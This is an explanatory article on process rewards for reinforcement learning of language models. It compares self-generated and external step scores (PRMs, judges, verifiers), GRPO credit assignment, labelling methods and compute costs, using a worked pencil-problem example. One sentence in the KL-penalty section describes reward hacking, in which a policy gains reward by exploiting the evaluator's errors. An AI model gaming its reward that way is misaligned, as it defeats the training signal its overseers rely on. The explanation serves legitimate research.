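# Process rewards from the policy itself or from an external evaluator: cost and distribution mismatch

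## What is a process reward, and who can supply it?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it write responses, scoring them, and making the better ones more likely. When a problem takes several steps, such as a math exercise or a programming task, the trainer can score the finished answer (an *outcome reward*), each intermediate step (a *process reward*), or both. Outcome rewards are often easy to compute because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key. Process rewards provide more information but are harder to obtain. Some researchers train a second model or use an existing one to score the steps, while others derive the scores from the model they are training.

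### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the problem and what it has written so far, together called the *prefix*, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, samples one, appends it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule for picking the next action, and one complete sampled response is a *rollout*. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) formalizes this as a standard decision process in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the new state is the prefix with that token appended. An action can also be larger than a token. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of reasoning as one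 action, and much of the later work scores text at that scale.

### One wrong solution, scored in different ways

Take a small problem. A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 18 pencils, and divides the rest equally among 6 pupils. How many does each pupil get? The answer is 7. Suppose the policy writes this:

1. 5 × 12 = 60 pencils.
2. 60 − 18 = 48 pencils left.
3. 48 ÷ 6 = 8, so each pupil gets 8.

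The second line is wrong (it should be 42). The third line divides correctly but inherits the mistake.

The outcome reward for this solution is 0. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), the last token receives that reward and earlier tokens receive none. Gibberish would also earn a 0. A process reward gives a score at the end of each line, and the obvious scores here are 1, 0, 0. They follow the rule of Uesato and colleagues, whose labels record whether *all the steps so far* are correct, so every line after the first major mistake counts as incorrect. A grader who judged the third line alone would give it a 1. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) avoided this issue by supervising its model only up to the first incorrect step.

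Another family of process rewards measures the chance of eventual success instead of the correctness of each step. The *value* of a prefix is the probability that a given policy reaches the right answer from there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our policy solves the pencil problem in 60 of 100 attempts from a blank page, 70 after writing line 1, 5 after line 2 and 2 after line 3. It still succeeds sometimes after line 2 because it occasionally notices the slip and goes back. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as this probability, so the three lines would score 0.70, 0.05 and 0.02. A stronger solver would recover from line 2 more often, so the same prefix would have a higher value under that policy.

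Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, prefer the change in value from one line to the next:

advantage of a step = value of the prefix with the step − value of the prefix without it

Here that gives +0.10, −0.65 and −0.03, so line 2 accounts for nearly all of the loss. More generally, an *advantage* is how much better an action turned out than some baseline. Setlur and colleagues object to raw value because it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. In their example, a search that ranks steps by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position and discards one that raises it by 0.20 from a weak position. They also doubt that correctness is the right target, since a policy may have to write a trivial or even a wrong line on its way to the answer. Whether that argument is persuasive depends on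 what the reward is for. Uesato and colleagues had education in mind, where a right answer with a bad explanation does harm, so a reward that tolerates wrong lines would be a poor fit.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

During training, the advantage acts as a multiplier on each token. *DRACO* (2026) gives the effect plainly: a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. The difficulty is finding the baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each prefix, and that network is commonly about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same problem and compares them with one another:

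advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four responses and their outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1.

If the faulty pencil solution is the second response, its advantage of −1 applies to all of its tokens. Training then lowers the probability of the correct step "5 × 12 = 60" with the same multiplier as the incorrect "48". Likewise, if a response contains a mistake but still reaches 7, the mistake is reinforced at +1. Mishra and colleagues prove that this uniform credit is a general property of GRPO when the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Larger groups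 don't make the credit finer. When Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, the updates moved along roughly two directions whether the group had two, four or eight responses, although larger groups sped up learning.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves, however, that GRPO does assign credit to parts of a response whenever responses in a group begin with the same text. If the first two responses both open with "5 × 12 = 60" and are equally long, the +1 and the −1 on that line cancel, and the update affects only the lines where the responses differ. Responses that differ from the first word onward get no such partial credit.

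*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards. It normalises the step scores across the whole group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Suppose half the step scores in the group are 1 and half are 0, so they normalise to +1 and −1. The pencil solution, scored 1, 0, 0, then has advantages of −1 on line 1, −2 on line 2 and −1 on line 3. The mistake on line 2 gets the largest penalty, but the correct first line is also penalised because its advantage includes the scores of the later lines. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version beat the outcome-only one. Setlur and colleagues put such gains from automatically labelled step rewards at only 1 to 2 percent.

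The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and many recipes subtract a *KL penalty* as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. *DeepSeekMath* computes the penalty for each token as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the two agree, u is 1 and the penalty is 0. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.19, which *DeepSeekMath* then multiplies by 0.04. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors without doing the task any better, because text with a very low probability under the reference model receives a large penalty. Some recent systems, including the open model OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral, leave the penalty out. The ratio of the two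 models' probabilities can also serve as a step reward.

### The first comparisons

The experiments comparing the two kinds of reward predate GRPO. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind worked with a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The methods differed little in how often they got the final answer wrong. Without any reward model, the error rate was 23.5 percent after training on final answers and 22.3 percent after imitating human solutions. The methods differed more in how often their reasoning was faulty. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4 percent contained a faulty step when the model had learned from final answers and had seen only five worked examples, compared with 3.8 percent for the best system built on step labels. The 12.4 percent figure depends heavily on how annotators' judgments are combined. It falls to 2.1 percent if both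 annotators have to flag the error and rises to 22.8 percent if one is enough.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question using the harder MATH problem set, about 800,000 human step labels and models built on GPT-4. They sampled many solutions to each problem and used a model trained on the step labels to pick the best one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems, well ahead of both a majority vote and a model trained on outcomes, and its lead grew with the number of samples. They attribute the difference from the earlier result mostly to the amount of step supervision. But they never trained the solution-writing model against these scores, so they did not test how well the scores would work as a training reward.

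### Four suppliers

Lightman and colleagues trained a *process reward model* (PRM), which is a model trained to score intermediate steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes some PRMs that read a prefix and output a number between 0 and 1, and others that write a critique before giving a verdict. The step labels used to train a PRM are expensive. They come from human annotators, formal tools, or a *completer*, a model that finishes a partial solution many times so that its success rate can serve as the label. A trainer can also use an existing PRM. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a published one, keeps it frozen, and combines its scores with a 0-or-1 outcome reward.

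A *verifier* is anything that decides whether an answer, proof or step is correct. An *exact* verifier decides by rule or by execution: it matches a number against a key, runs a program on test cases, or checks a formal proof. *VeriGate* (2026) makes the usual argument that outcome rewards from a trustworthy verifier are reliable and difficult to hack, whereas a PRM is a learned model and can be biased or badly calibrated. But in ordinary written mathematics, exact verifiers can check the final answer but seldom the steps before it. Uesato and colleagues hired annotators because they had no reliable program for checking the intermediate steps.

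An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to assess a response or a step, without training on this policy's output. It needs criteria, and *FaithMed* (2026), a paper on medical reasoning, gives an example of criteria for single steps. Its rubric has five headings. "Ask" applies to the opening step, "Acquire" to a search for evidence, "Appraise" and "Apply" to a step that follows retrieved evidence, and "Assess" to the final answer.

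PRMs, verifiers and judges are all *external evaluators* when they are separate from the policy. The other supplier is the policy itself, which can produce scores in several ways. A formula can turn its existing token probabilities into step rewards. The policy can also complete its own prefixes many times and count the successes, or it can be prompted to grade its own steps, as a judge would. Scores from any of these methods are *self-generated process rewards*. According to *P2S* (2026), their appeal is that nobody has to develop and maintain an additional reward model during training. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) notes that formulas over existing rollouts add very little computation, while extra sampling gives accurate estimates but requires more computation as the number of points to estimate grows.

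### Who computes the score, and where the information comes from

A reward that a model generates for itself can still depend on supervision, because the information about correctness may come from a source other than the model that computes the score. People often overlook this and speak of self-generated rewards as unsupervised. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a machine can do all the scoring while an expert has written every reference answer, in which case each new task still needs a new answer.

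| Process reward | What computes it | Where the information about correctness comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | a separate model | the annotators |
| PRM trained on a completer's success rates | a separate model | the answer key |
| Exact verifier running test cases | a program | the tests |
| LLM judge with a rubric | a separate model | the rubric and the judge's own knowledge |
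| Policy finishing its own prefixes and checking the answers | the policy | the answer key |
| Policy rescoring its response with the answer in view | the policy | the answer key or other feedback |
| Policy's confidence in its own text | the policy | the policy alone |

The second-last row is the most likely to mislead. Researchers call the policy in that role a *self-teacher*. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model writes a response, receives feedback on it, and then recomputes the probability of each token it wrote. Tokens that have become less likely lose credit. No second model takes part, but the self-teacher depends on the feedback. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) lists examples such as ground-truth answers, test cases and compiler errors. Without such feedback, the self-teacher would have no more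 information than the policy had when it wrote the response.

Conversely, an external evaluator can be trained without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to write a verdict on every step and then on the final answer, but rewards it only for the final verdict. The model should learn to judge the steps anyway, on the theory that predicting the outcome well requires tracking them. Uesato and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2022, when reward models trained on outcome labels agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels, though they cautioned that the effect might be specific to their dataset.

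Only the rewards in the last row of the table need neither a second model nor an answer key. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) surveys such rewards, which are based on a model's certainty or the entropy of its predictions (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens). Yang and colleagues warn that low entropy or high probability doesn't establish that a text is correct, and that confidence-based rewards can reinforce mistakes that a model's outputs share. A policy that is confident that 60 − 18 = 48 would give line 2 of the pencil solution a high score, because the reward doesn't check the arithmetic.

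## What does it cost to build a step-level evaluator?

A developer can set up an LLM judge by writing a prompt, but has to train a PRM on labelled steps. The labels usually cost more than the training.

### Human annotators

The 800,000 human step labels from Lightman and colleagues form the PRM800K dataset, which covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*). If an annotator needs one minute per step and earns $20 an hour (both figures are assumptions), the labels would take about 13,300 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person, and cost roughly $270,000. The true wage is probably higher, since annotators must be able to check competition mathematics.

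Human labels also contain mistakes. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that annotators qualified for PRM800K by agreeing with reference labels more than 75 percent of the time, so in the worst case a quarter of the labels could be wrong. A more practical limitation is that PRM800K covers only mathematics, so a developer working in another field would have to collect new labels.

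### Finishing the solution many times

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, replaces the annotators with a completer and an answer key. After every step, the completer finishes the solution several times. The step then gets either a *soft* label, the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, or a *hard* label, which is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise.

The second line of the pencil solution from the previous section contains the error 60 − 18 = 48. If six of eight completions succeed after line 1, one of eight after line 2 and none of eight after line 3, the soft labels are 0.75, 0.125 and 0, and the hard labels are 1, 1 and 0. Because the completer recovered from the error once, the hard labels place it on line 3 instead of line 2.

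Duan and colleagues estimate the cost of this procedure in generated tokens:

tokens = N × S × 8 × R/2

N is the number of solutions to label, and S is the average number of steps in each. The completer generates 8 new completions from every step. R is the average length of a full solution in tokens. The formula halves R because each completion covers only the rest of the solution, which is nearly all of it after the first step and almost nothing after the last. If the steps are about equally long, the average completion is about half a solution.

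Duan and colleagues measured S and R on about a million solutions by Qwen models and found 8.845 steps and 625 tokens. For N they used 860,000, the size of a dataset that Alibaba's Qwen team had labelled in this way. The result is

860,000 × 8.845 × 8 × 312.5 ≈ 19 billion tokens

or about 22,000 tokens per solution. It takes roughly 35 times as much text to label a solution as to write it.

This estimate is probably a little high, because the average completion is somewhat shorter than half a solution, and a developer who labels the steps in order can stop at the first one from which every completion fails. However, the formula leaves out the computation needed to read each prefix. The token count alone also doesn't determine the price, because a token from a 72-billion-parameter completer costs far more than one from a 7-billion-parameter completer, and the Qwen team used both sizes.

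OmegaPRM, another method from 2024, uses binary search to find the first error, so fewer steps need completions. If any completions from the middle of the solution succeed, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first. A 16-step solution needs about four rounds of completions instead of 16. The search relies on completions failing once the prefix contains an error. In the pencil example, it would make the same mistake as the hard labels, since one completion succeeded after the faulty line.

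### Asking a judge

An LLM judge can label a whole solution in one pass. Duan and colleagues prompted theirs, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, to analyse the solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error. It wrote about 1,920 tokens per solution, which is three times the length of the solution but less than a tenth of the tokens needed for the completions.

Their own method, ActPRM, saves money by sending the judge only the solutions that the PRM under training is uncertain about. The PRM has a set of small output layers, or *heads*, that each predict whether a step is correct. The judge labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads disagree or their average prediction is not confident. In a test on 100,000 solutions, training on half the labels, chosen this way, matched the accuracy of training on all of them. From a pool of 1.06 million solutions,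 ActPRM sent 563,030 to the judge.

The table applies the formulas of Duan and colleagues to several published PRMs. UniversalPRM asks a judge about each solution with four different prompts.

| Labelling method | Solutions labelled | Tokens generated | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 860,000 | 19.0 billion | 22,100 |
| One judge | 860,000 | 1.7 billion | 1,900 |
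| Completions and a judge (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 20.7 billion | 24,000 |
| One judge, four prompts (UniversalPRM) | 690,000 | 5.3 billion | 7,700 |
| One judge, uncertain solutions only (ActPRM) | 624,000 | 1.2 billion | 1,900 |

All the judge figures assume answers as long as QwQ-32B's. The Qwen team used a different judge, so its row is the least certain.

### Labelling costs more than training

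Some developers have published how much compute they measured. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs for math problems that include pictures. They labelled about 300,000 solutions by repeated completion, which took 20 days on eight AMD MI-250 GPUs, or 3,840 GPU-hours. Training a PRM on those labels took 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the labels cost about $7,700 and the training about $190.

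They then tried a much smaller dataset, keeping only the step labels on which a weak completer and a strong one agreed. Producing 5,000 solutions this way took 10 hours on the same GPUs, and training took 12 minutes. At picking the best of eight answers on the MathVista benchmark, the PRM trained on 300,000 solutions reached 75.5 percent and the one trained on 5,000 reached 75.2 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for a majority vote.

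The saving comes almost entirely from using fewer solutions. The two-completer method took more GPU time per solution in the final dataset (58 seconds compared with 46). So few solutions were enough partly because both PRMs started from an outcome reward model that had already learned from about 600,000 responses, and the GPU-hours above don't include that stage. In a related comparison, training on 5,000 solutions with ordinary completion labels gave 73.6 percent, and training on 5,000 filtered solutions gave 74.8 percent. The filter helped, but much of the 300,000-solution dataset seems to have been unnecessary for this test.

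Once the labels exist, training takes fairly little compute. Pisano and Navigli needed 32 to 48 GPU-hours on A100s to train a PRM of 7 or 8 billion parameters on PRM800K or the Math-Shepherd data, and 56 to 80 when they added a second dataset of their own. They limited the compute by updating only a small set of added weights.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), collects figures from other projects. For a PRM called HRM, building the data took 2,457 A100 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times the 120 or so needed for training. For a PRM that scores database queries, the data took 72 GPU-hours and training took 28. Building StepWiser's data took 14 days on eight A100s, while VersaPRM's labels cost less than $100 through a commercial service.

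The evaluators in the survey took from a few GPU-hours to several thousand to train. The high figures tend to be for large general-purpose reward models, or for evaluators trained by reinforcement learning, which must generate and score text throughout training. For those, training may well cost more than labelling. Liu and colleagues warn that many papers don't report their costs, so these examples may not be typical. A developer who wants fresh labels as the policy changes has to pay for labelling more than once.

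### What cheaper labels lose in accuracy

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the three sources of labels directly. The Qwen team labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by repeated completion and once with the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set and a third on PRM800K, which had 264,000 usable samples.

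They tested the PRMs in two ways. ProcessBench is a set of solutions in which experts have marked the first error, if any. A PRM has to find that error or report that every step is correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on those without one, so a PRM that approves everything scores zero. In the second test, best-of-8, the PRM picks one of eight sampled solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

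| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The human labels were the best for finding errors, even though there were far fewer of them. The cheaper labels did worse mainly on hard problems. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the completion-trained PRM came first, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 68.2 for the human-trained PRM. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, its F1 fell to 19.8, while the human-trained PRM scored 44.3.

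The best-of-8 ranking is the reverse, although the differences are small and none of the three beat a majority vote (66.2 percent). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach a right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-8 counts these solutions as successes, so catching the faulty step doesn't raise a PRM's score and may lower it. Completion labels have a similar weakness because they record whether the answer is still reachable, not whether the step is right. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, a PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 38.2 percent for one trained on PRM800K.

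The ProcessBench result is more relevant for a trainer who has an answer key, because the outcome reward already identifies wrong answers and the trainer needs the PRM to find the faults that the outcome reward misses. The near-tie in *Athena* is also a best-of-8 result, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by combining the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the completions and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The filter requires both kinds of label for every solution and discards most of them, so each solution kept takes about 60,000 generated tokens. Using the judge alone would have given a similar score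 with about a twelfth of the total tokens. The Qwen team later filtered 3 million samples and kept half. By the formula above, the completions for those samples would have taken around 66 billion tokens. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM, also trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

Labels are also more accurate where two completers agree. Wang and colleagues checked completion labels against human ones for 50 problems from PRM800K. The weak completer's labels were right 78.2 percent of the time and the strong one's 83.4 percent. Where the two agreed, the labels were right 94.1 percent of the time. For two strong completers, the figure was only 85.6 percent, presumably because they recover from the same wrong steps.

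Whether human labels are better than judge labels depends on the judge. QwQ-32B, which Duan and colleagues used, scores 81.6 on ProcessBench when used directly. A PRM trained on 100,000 solutions it labelled scored 67.3, well above the 56 to 57.5 of comparable PRMs trained on PRM800K, and the final ActPRM model reached 75.0. Duan and colleagues attribute the improvement over PRM800K to the variety of their problems, since each of the 100,000 solutions answered a different one. But the labeller also changed, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of variety. Either way, with a judge this strong, the cost of human labelling is hard to justify for this kind of mathematics.

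### Training without step labels

A developer can also try to avoid collecting step labels. FreePRM, a 2025 method, gives every step in a solution the label of its final answer, so it needs an answer key but no completions. Many of these labels are wrong, since a failed solution usually begins with some correct steps. FreePRM therefore lets the model assign part of its probability to a third, "buffer" category, which reduces the effect of the wrong labels.

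Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the answer key as well. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that an existing language model gives to each sign. To score a guess about where the first error is, they multiply the probability of a plus after every earlier step by the probability of a minus after the suspected one. (In practice they add logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

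Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after line 1 of the pencil solution, 0.4 after line 2 and 0.7 after line 3. The possible verdicts then score as follows:

- error on line 1: 0.1
- error on line 2: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- error on line 3: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108
- no error: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252

Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and then train a process reward model (PRM) by reinforcement learning to choose the verdicts with the highest scores. They had to add a correction because the joint score could become very high when every solution in the batch received the same verdict, whatever the solutions contained.

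The resulting PRM beat the same language model used as a judge by up to 15 percentage points on ProcessBench. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM on the same solutions with human labels. The extra ten GPU-hours cost very little compared with 800,000 human annotations. But the training gets its only information about correctness from the language model's own probabilities, so it can't correct a mistake that the model confidently accepts.

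Pisano and Navigli get exact labels by using planning puzzles instead of math problems. In these puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving packages between cities, a conventional program can check whether each move is legal and whether it belongs to a shortest solution. The program labelled about a million steps without using a GPU. A PRM trained on the puzzles alone scored only 18.4 on ProcessBench, so these labels don't replace mathematical ones. But adding them to the Math-Shepherd data raised the score from 30.4 to 44.0, and adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9, so they helped more where the existing labels were poor.

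## What does it cost to run one, in training and at inference?

A developer pays for step labels once, but a PRM or judge has to score new responses throughout training. In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on four responses to each of 256 problems per training step, or about 440,000 responses over 432 training steps. If the finished model also relies on a verifier to choose among its answers, the verifier has to keep scoring responses for as long as people use the model.

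### What a second model adds to training

The weights of a 7-billion-parameter PRM take up 14 GB at two bytes each. Updating the PRM during training also requires gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages, which bring the total to roughly 112 GB. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB, which the PRM has to share with the policy, the policy's optimizer and the text being processed. Wu and colleagues point out that the extra model therefore limits the batch size, so the GPUs process less text per second. The PRM also has to be run on every response to score it, and updating it adds a separate optimization step.

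Wu and colleagues timed three methods on eight A800 GPUs. GRPO used only outcome rewards. PRIME trains a second language model alongside the policy and computes token rewards from it. SPRO, their own method, computes the rewards from the policy's token probabilities. The first four columns of numbers are seconds per training step, and the last is the total converted to GPU-hours for a full run.

| Method | Sampling | Rewards and advantages | Parameter updates | Total | GPU-hours for 432 training steps |
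|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 210.8 | 475.1 | 381.9 | 1,068.0 | 1,025 |
| GRPO | 195.7 | 0.07 | 76.4 | 272.3 | 261 |
| SPRO | 169.3 | 0.20 | 58.3 | 228.0 | 219 |

At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, PRIME's second model adds about $1,500 to the run. PRIME doesn't need step labels, so this cost replaces the labelling cost.

Wu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and their figure for PRIME looks high. A rough check is possible with a standard approximation, which Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, also use. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter:

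operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

The PRIME-trained policy wrote about 1,300 tokens per answer on the math benchmarks, so 1,024 responses contain about 1.3 million tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations to read them. Eight A800s can do at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so reading them would take 7 seconds at full speed and perhaps 20 in practice. Training on the same text takes about three times as long as reading it. Even if the PRM also scores responses that the trainer later discards, it should add roughly 100 seconds, but PRIME took 796 seconds longer than GRPO.

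Most of the difference probably comes from the shortage of memory, which can force the trainer to move models on and off the GPUs, or from the implementation. More GPUs or better-tuned code could make the penalty much smaller.

SPRO's 44-second advantage over GRPO is explained more simply by its policy's shorter responses, which take less time to sample and to train on. SPRO also requires running the reference model on the responses. The 0.20 seconds for rewards can't include that step, so its time must be in another column. SPRO would use somewhat more memory and computation per token than a GRPO recipe without a KL penalty, which doesn't need a reference model.

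Wu and colleagues also report that SPRO matched GRPO's accuracy in 29 percent of the GPU-hours. Each SPRO training step took 84 percent as long as a GRPO step, so most of the saving must come from SPRO needing only about a third as many steps.

### How often the PRM checks a solution

At inference there are no updates, so the total compute is the generator's operations plus the PRM's. If the generator and the PRM each have 7 billion parameters and a solution has eight steps of 75 tokens each, writing the solution takes 2 × 7 billion × 600 = 8.4 trillion operations.

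The compute needed for checking depends on how much text the PRM has to process each time. It can cache its intermediate results and process only the new text, or it can reprocess the solution from the beginning. The table gives the total compute for the generator and the PRM, in trillions of operations.

| What the PRM reads | Checking every step | Checking every fourth step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new text | 16.8 | 16.8 |
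| The whole solution so far | 46.2 | 21.0 |

With a cache, the PRM processes each of the 600 tokens once, however often it scores. Without a cache, it processes 75 + 150 + … + 600 = 2,700 tokens if it scores every step, and 300 + 600 = 900 if it scores every fourth step. During training, the PRM receives complete responses, so it can score all the steps in one pass and the first row applies.

The frequency of checks matters more in a search, where the PRM's scores decide which partial solutions the generator continues. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a search that keeps the best few partial solutions and tries several continuations of each. Suppose it keeps four, tries four continuations of each, and builds solutions of eight steps. If the PRM checks every step, the generator writes 16 candidates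 for each of the eight steps, or 128 steps in total. If the PRM checks every fourth step, the generator extends each of the four solutions by three steps without branching, then writes four alternatives for the fourth. That is 4 × (3 + 4) = 28 steps per round, or 56 over two rounds.

With a cached PRM, the total falls from 269 trillion to 118 trillion operations. The reduction comes from trying fewer alternatives, and the PRM uses less compute only because it processes less text.

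Less frequent checking can also improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that over half of the PRM scores they examined changed by less than 1 percent of the score range across two steps, so many checks provided little new information. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, checking every third step reached about 88 percent accuracy on 500 MATH problems, while checking every step needed four times the compute to reach 87.5 percent. A weaker general-purpose generator, Llama-3.2-3B, did best on the same problems when the PRM checked every step.

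The effect of difficulty is less clear. Within MATH, the harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the still harder AIME competition problems, less frequent checks tended to do better at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from a broader search, or that the PRM's step scores are less useful there.

Their compute figures count each PRM call as if the PRM read only one token. For a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and a 7-billion-parameter generator, reading all the text would add about 21 percent to the compute used for generation. If the PRM uses a cache, this extra compute is proportional to the amount of text generated, so the comparison between checking frequencies should still hold.

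### A PRM larger than the generator

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. They estimate that producing five solutions to a MATH problem takes 9.1 trillion operations without the PRM and 52.0 trillion with it. The PRM therefore used 4.7 times as much compute as the generator, which is also the ratio of their sizes.

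For slightly less compute (44.6 trillion operations), the generator could write 25 solutions and take a majority vote. On MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data, five scored solutions gave 78.0 percent accuracy, compared with 76.5 percent for 25 unscored ones. The two were level on olympiad mathematics, and the 25-solution vote was ahead by 1.9 to 4.6 points on the science, commonsense and logic benchmarks. A large PRM is hard to justify for a small generator unless the problems are close to its training data.

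Using the PRM during generation raises the cost further, and the benefit depends heavily on the search method. Fadeeva and colleagues propose accepting or rejecting each candidate step at random, with probabilities based on the PRM's score and a second model's prediction of eventual success. Their method averaged 63.1 percent across the five benchmarks and used an estimated 290 trillion operations per MATH problem. A search that kept the partial solutions with the highest step scores used 339 trillion and averaged 46.0 percent. A majority vote of five unscored solutions averaged 53.0 percent.

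### Reading takes less time than writing

Operation counts make a PRM look slower than it is. A model reads all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, but it writes one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token. Reading a text can therefore take much less time than writing it, even when the two models are the same size and do the same number of operations.

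In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) estimate the L40S GPU time for their experiments. They generated math solutions with two 7-billion-parameter models and one 14-billion-parameter model, and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. For programming, they used a smaller generator and a reward model that scores whole programs. The last column gives their estimates divided by the number of responses.

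| Task | Responses | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing math solutions | 92,160 | 48–60 | 1.9–2.3 |
| Scoring them with a 7B PRM | 92,160 | 4–6 | 0.16–0.23 |
| Writing programs with a 3B model | 168,448 | 26–40 | 0.56–0.85 |
| Scoring programs with an 8B reward model | 42,496 | 2–3 | 0.17–0.25 |

In mathematics, scoring took about a tenth as long as generation, although it should have needed about three-quarters as many operations based on the models' sizes. The ratio of total GPU-hours was similar for programs, but Dughmi and colleagues scored only a quarter of the programs they generated. Per program, scoring took about 30 percent as long as generation, since the reward model was larger than the generator.

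An exact verifier also takes compute. Running the hidden tests took 20 to 30 seconds of CPU time per program, or 250 to 400 CPU-hours in total. CPU time is much cheaper than GPU time, but a training run would have to wait for the tests to finish unless it had plenty of processors or could do other work in the meantime.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A verifier that writes an analysis before its verdict generates it one token at a time, as the policy does. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares such a verifier with one that produces a score in a single pass. Both judge complete answers, so neither is a PRM, but the difference in cost would also apply to step scores. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each problem from the 2025 AIME. The single-pass verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and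 the one that writes an analysis, Heimdall, had 32 billion.

| Task, for 32 answers | Operations | Seconds on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 |
| Scoring each in one pass | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 |
| Written verification, once per answer | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not reported |
| Written verification, twice per answer | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 |

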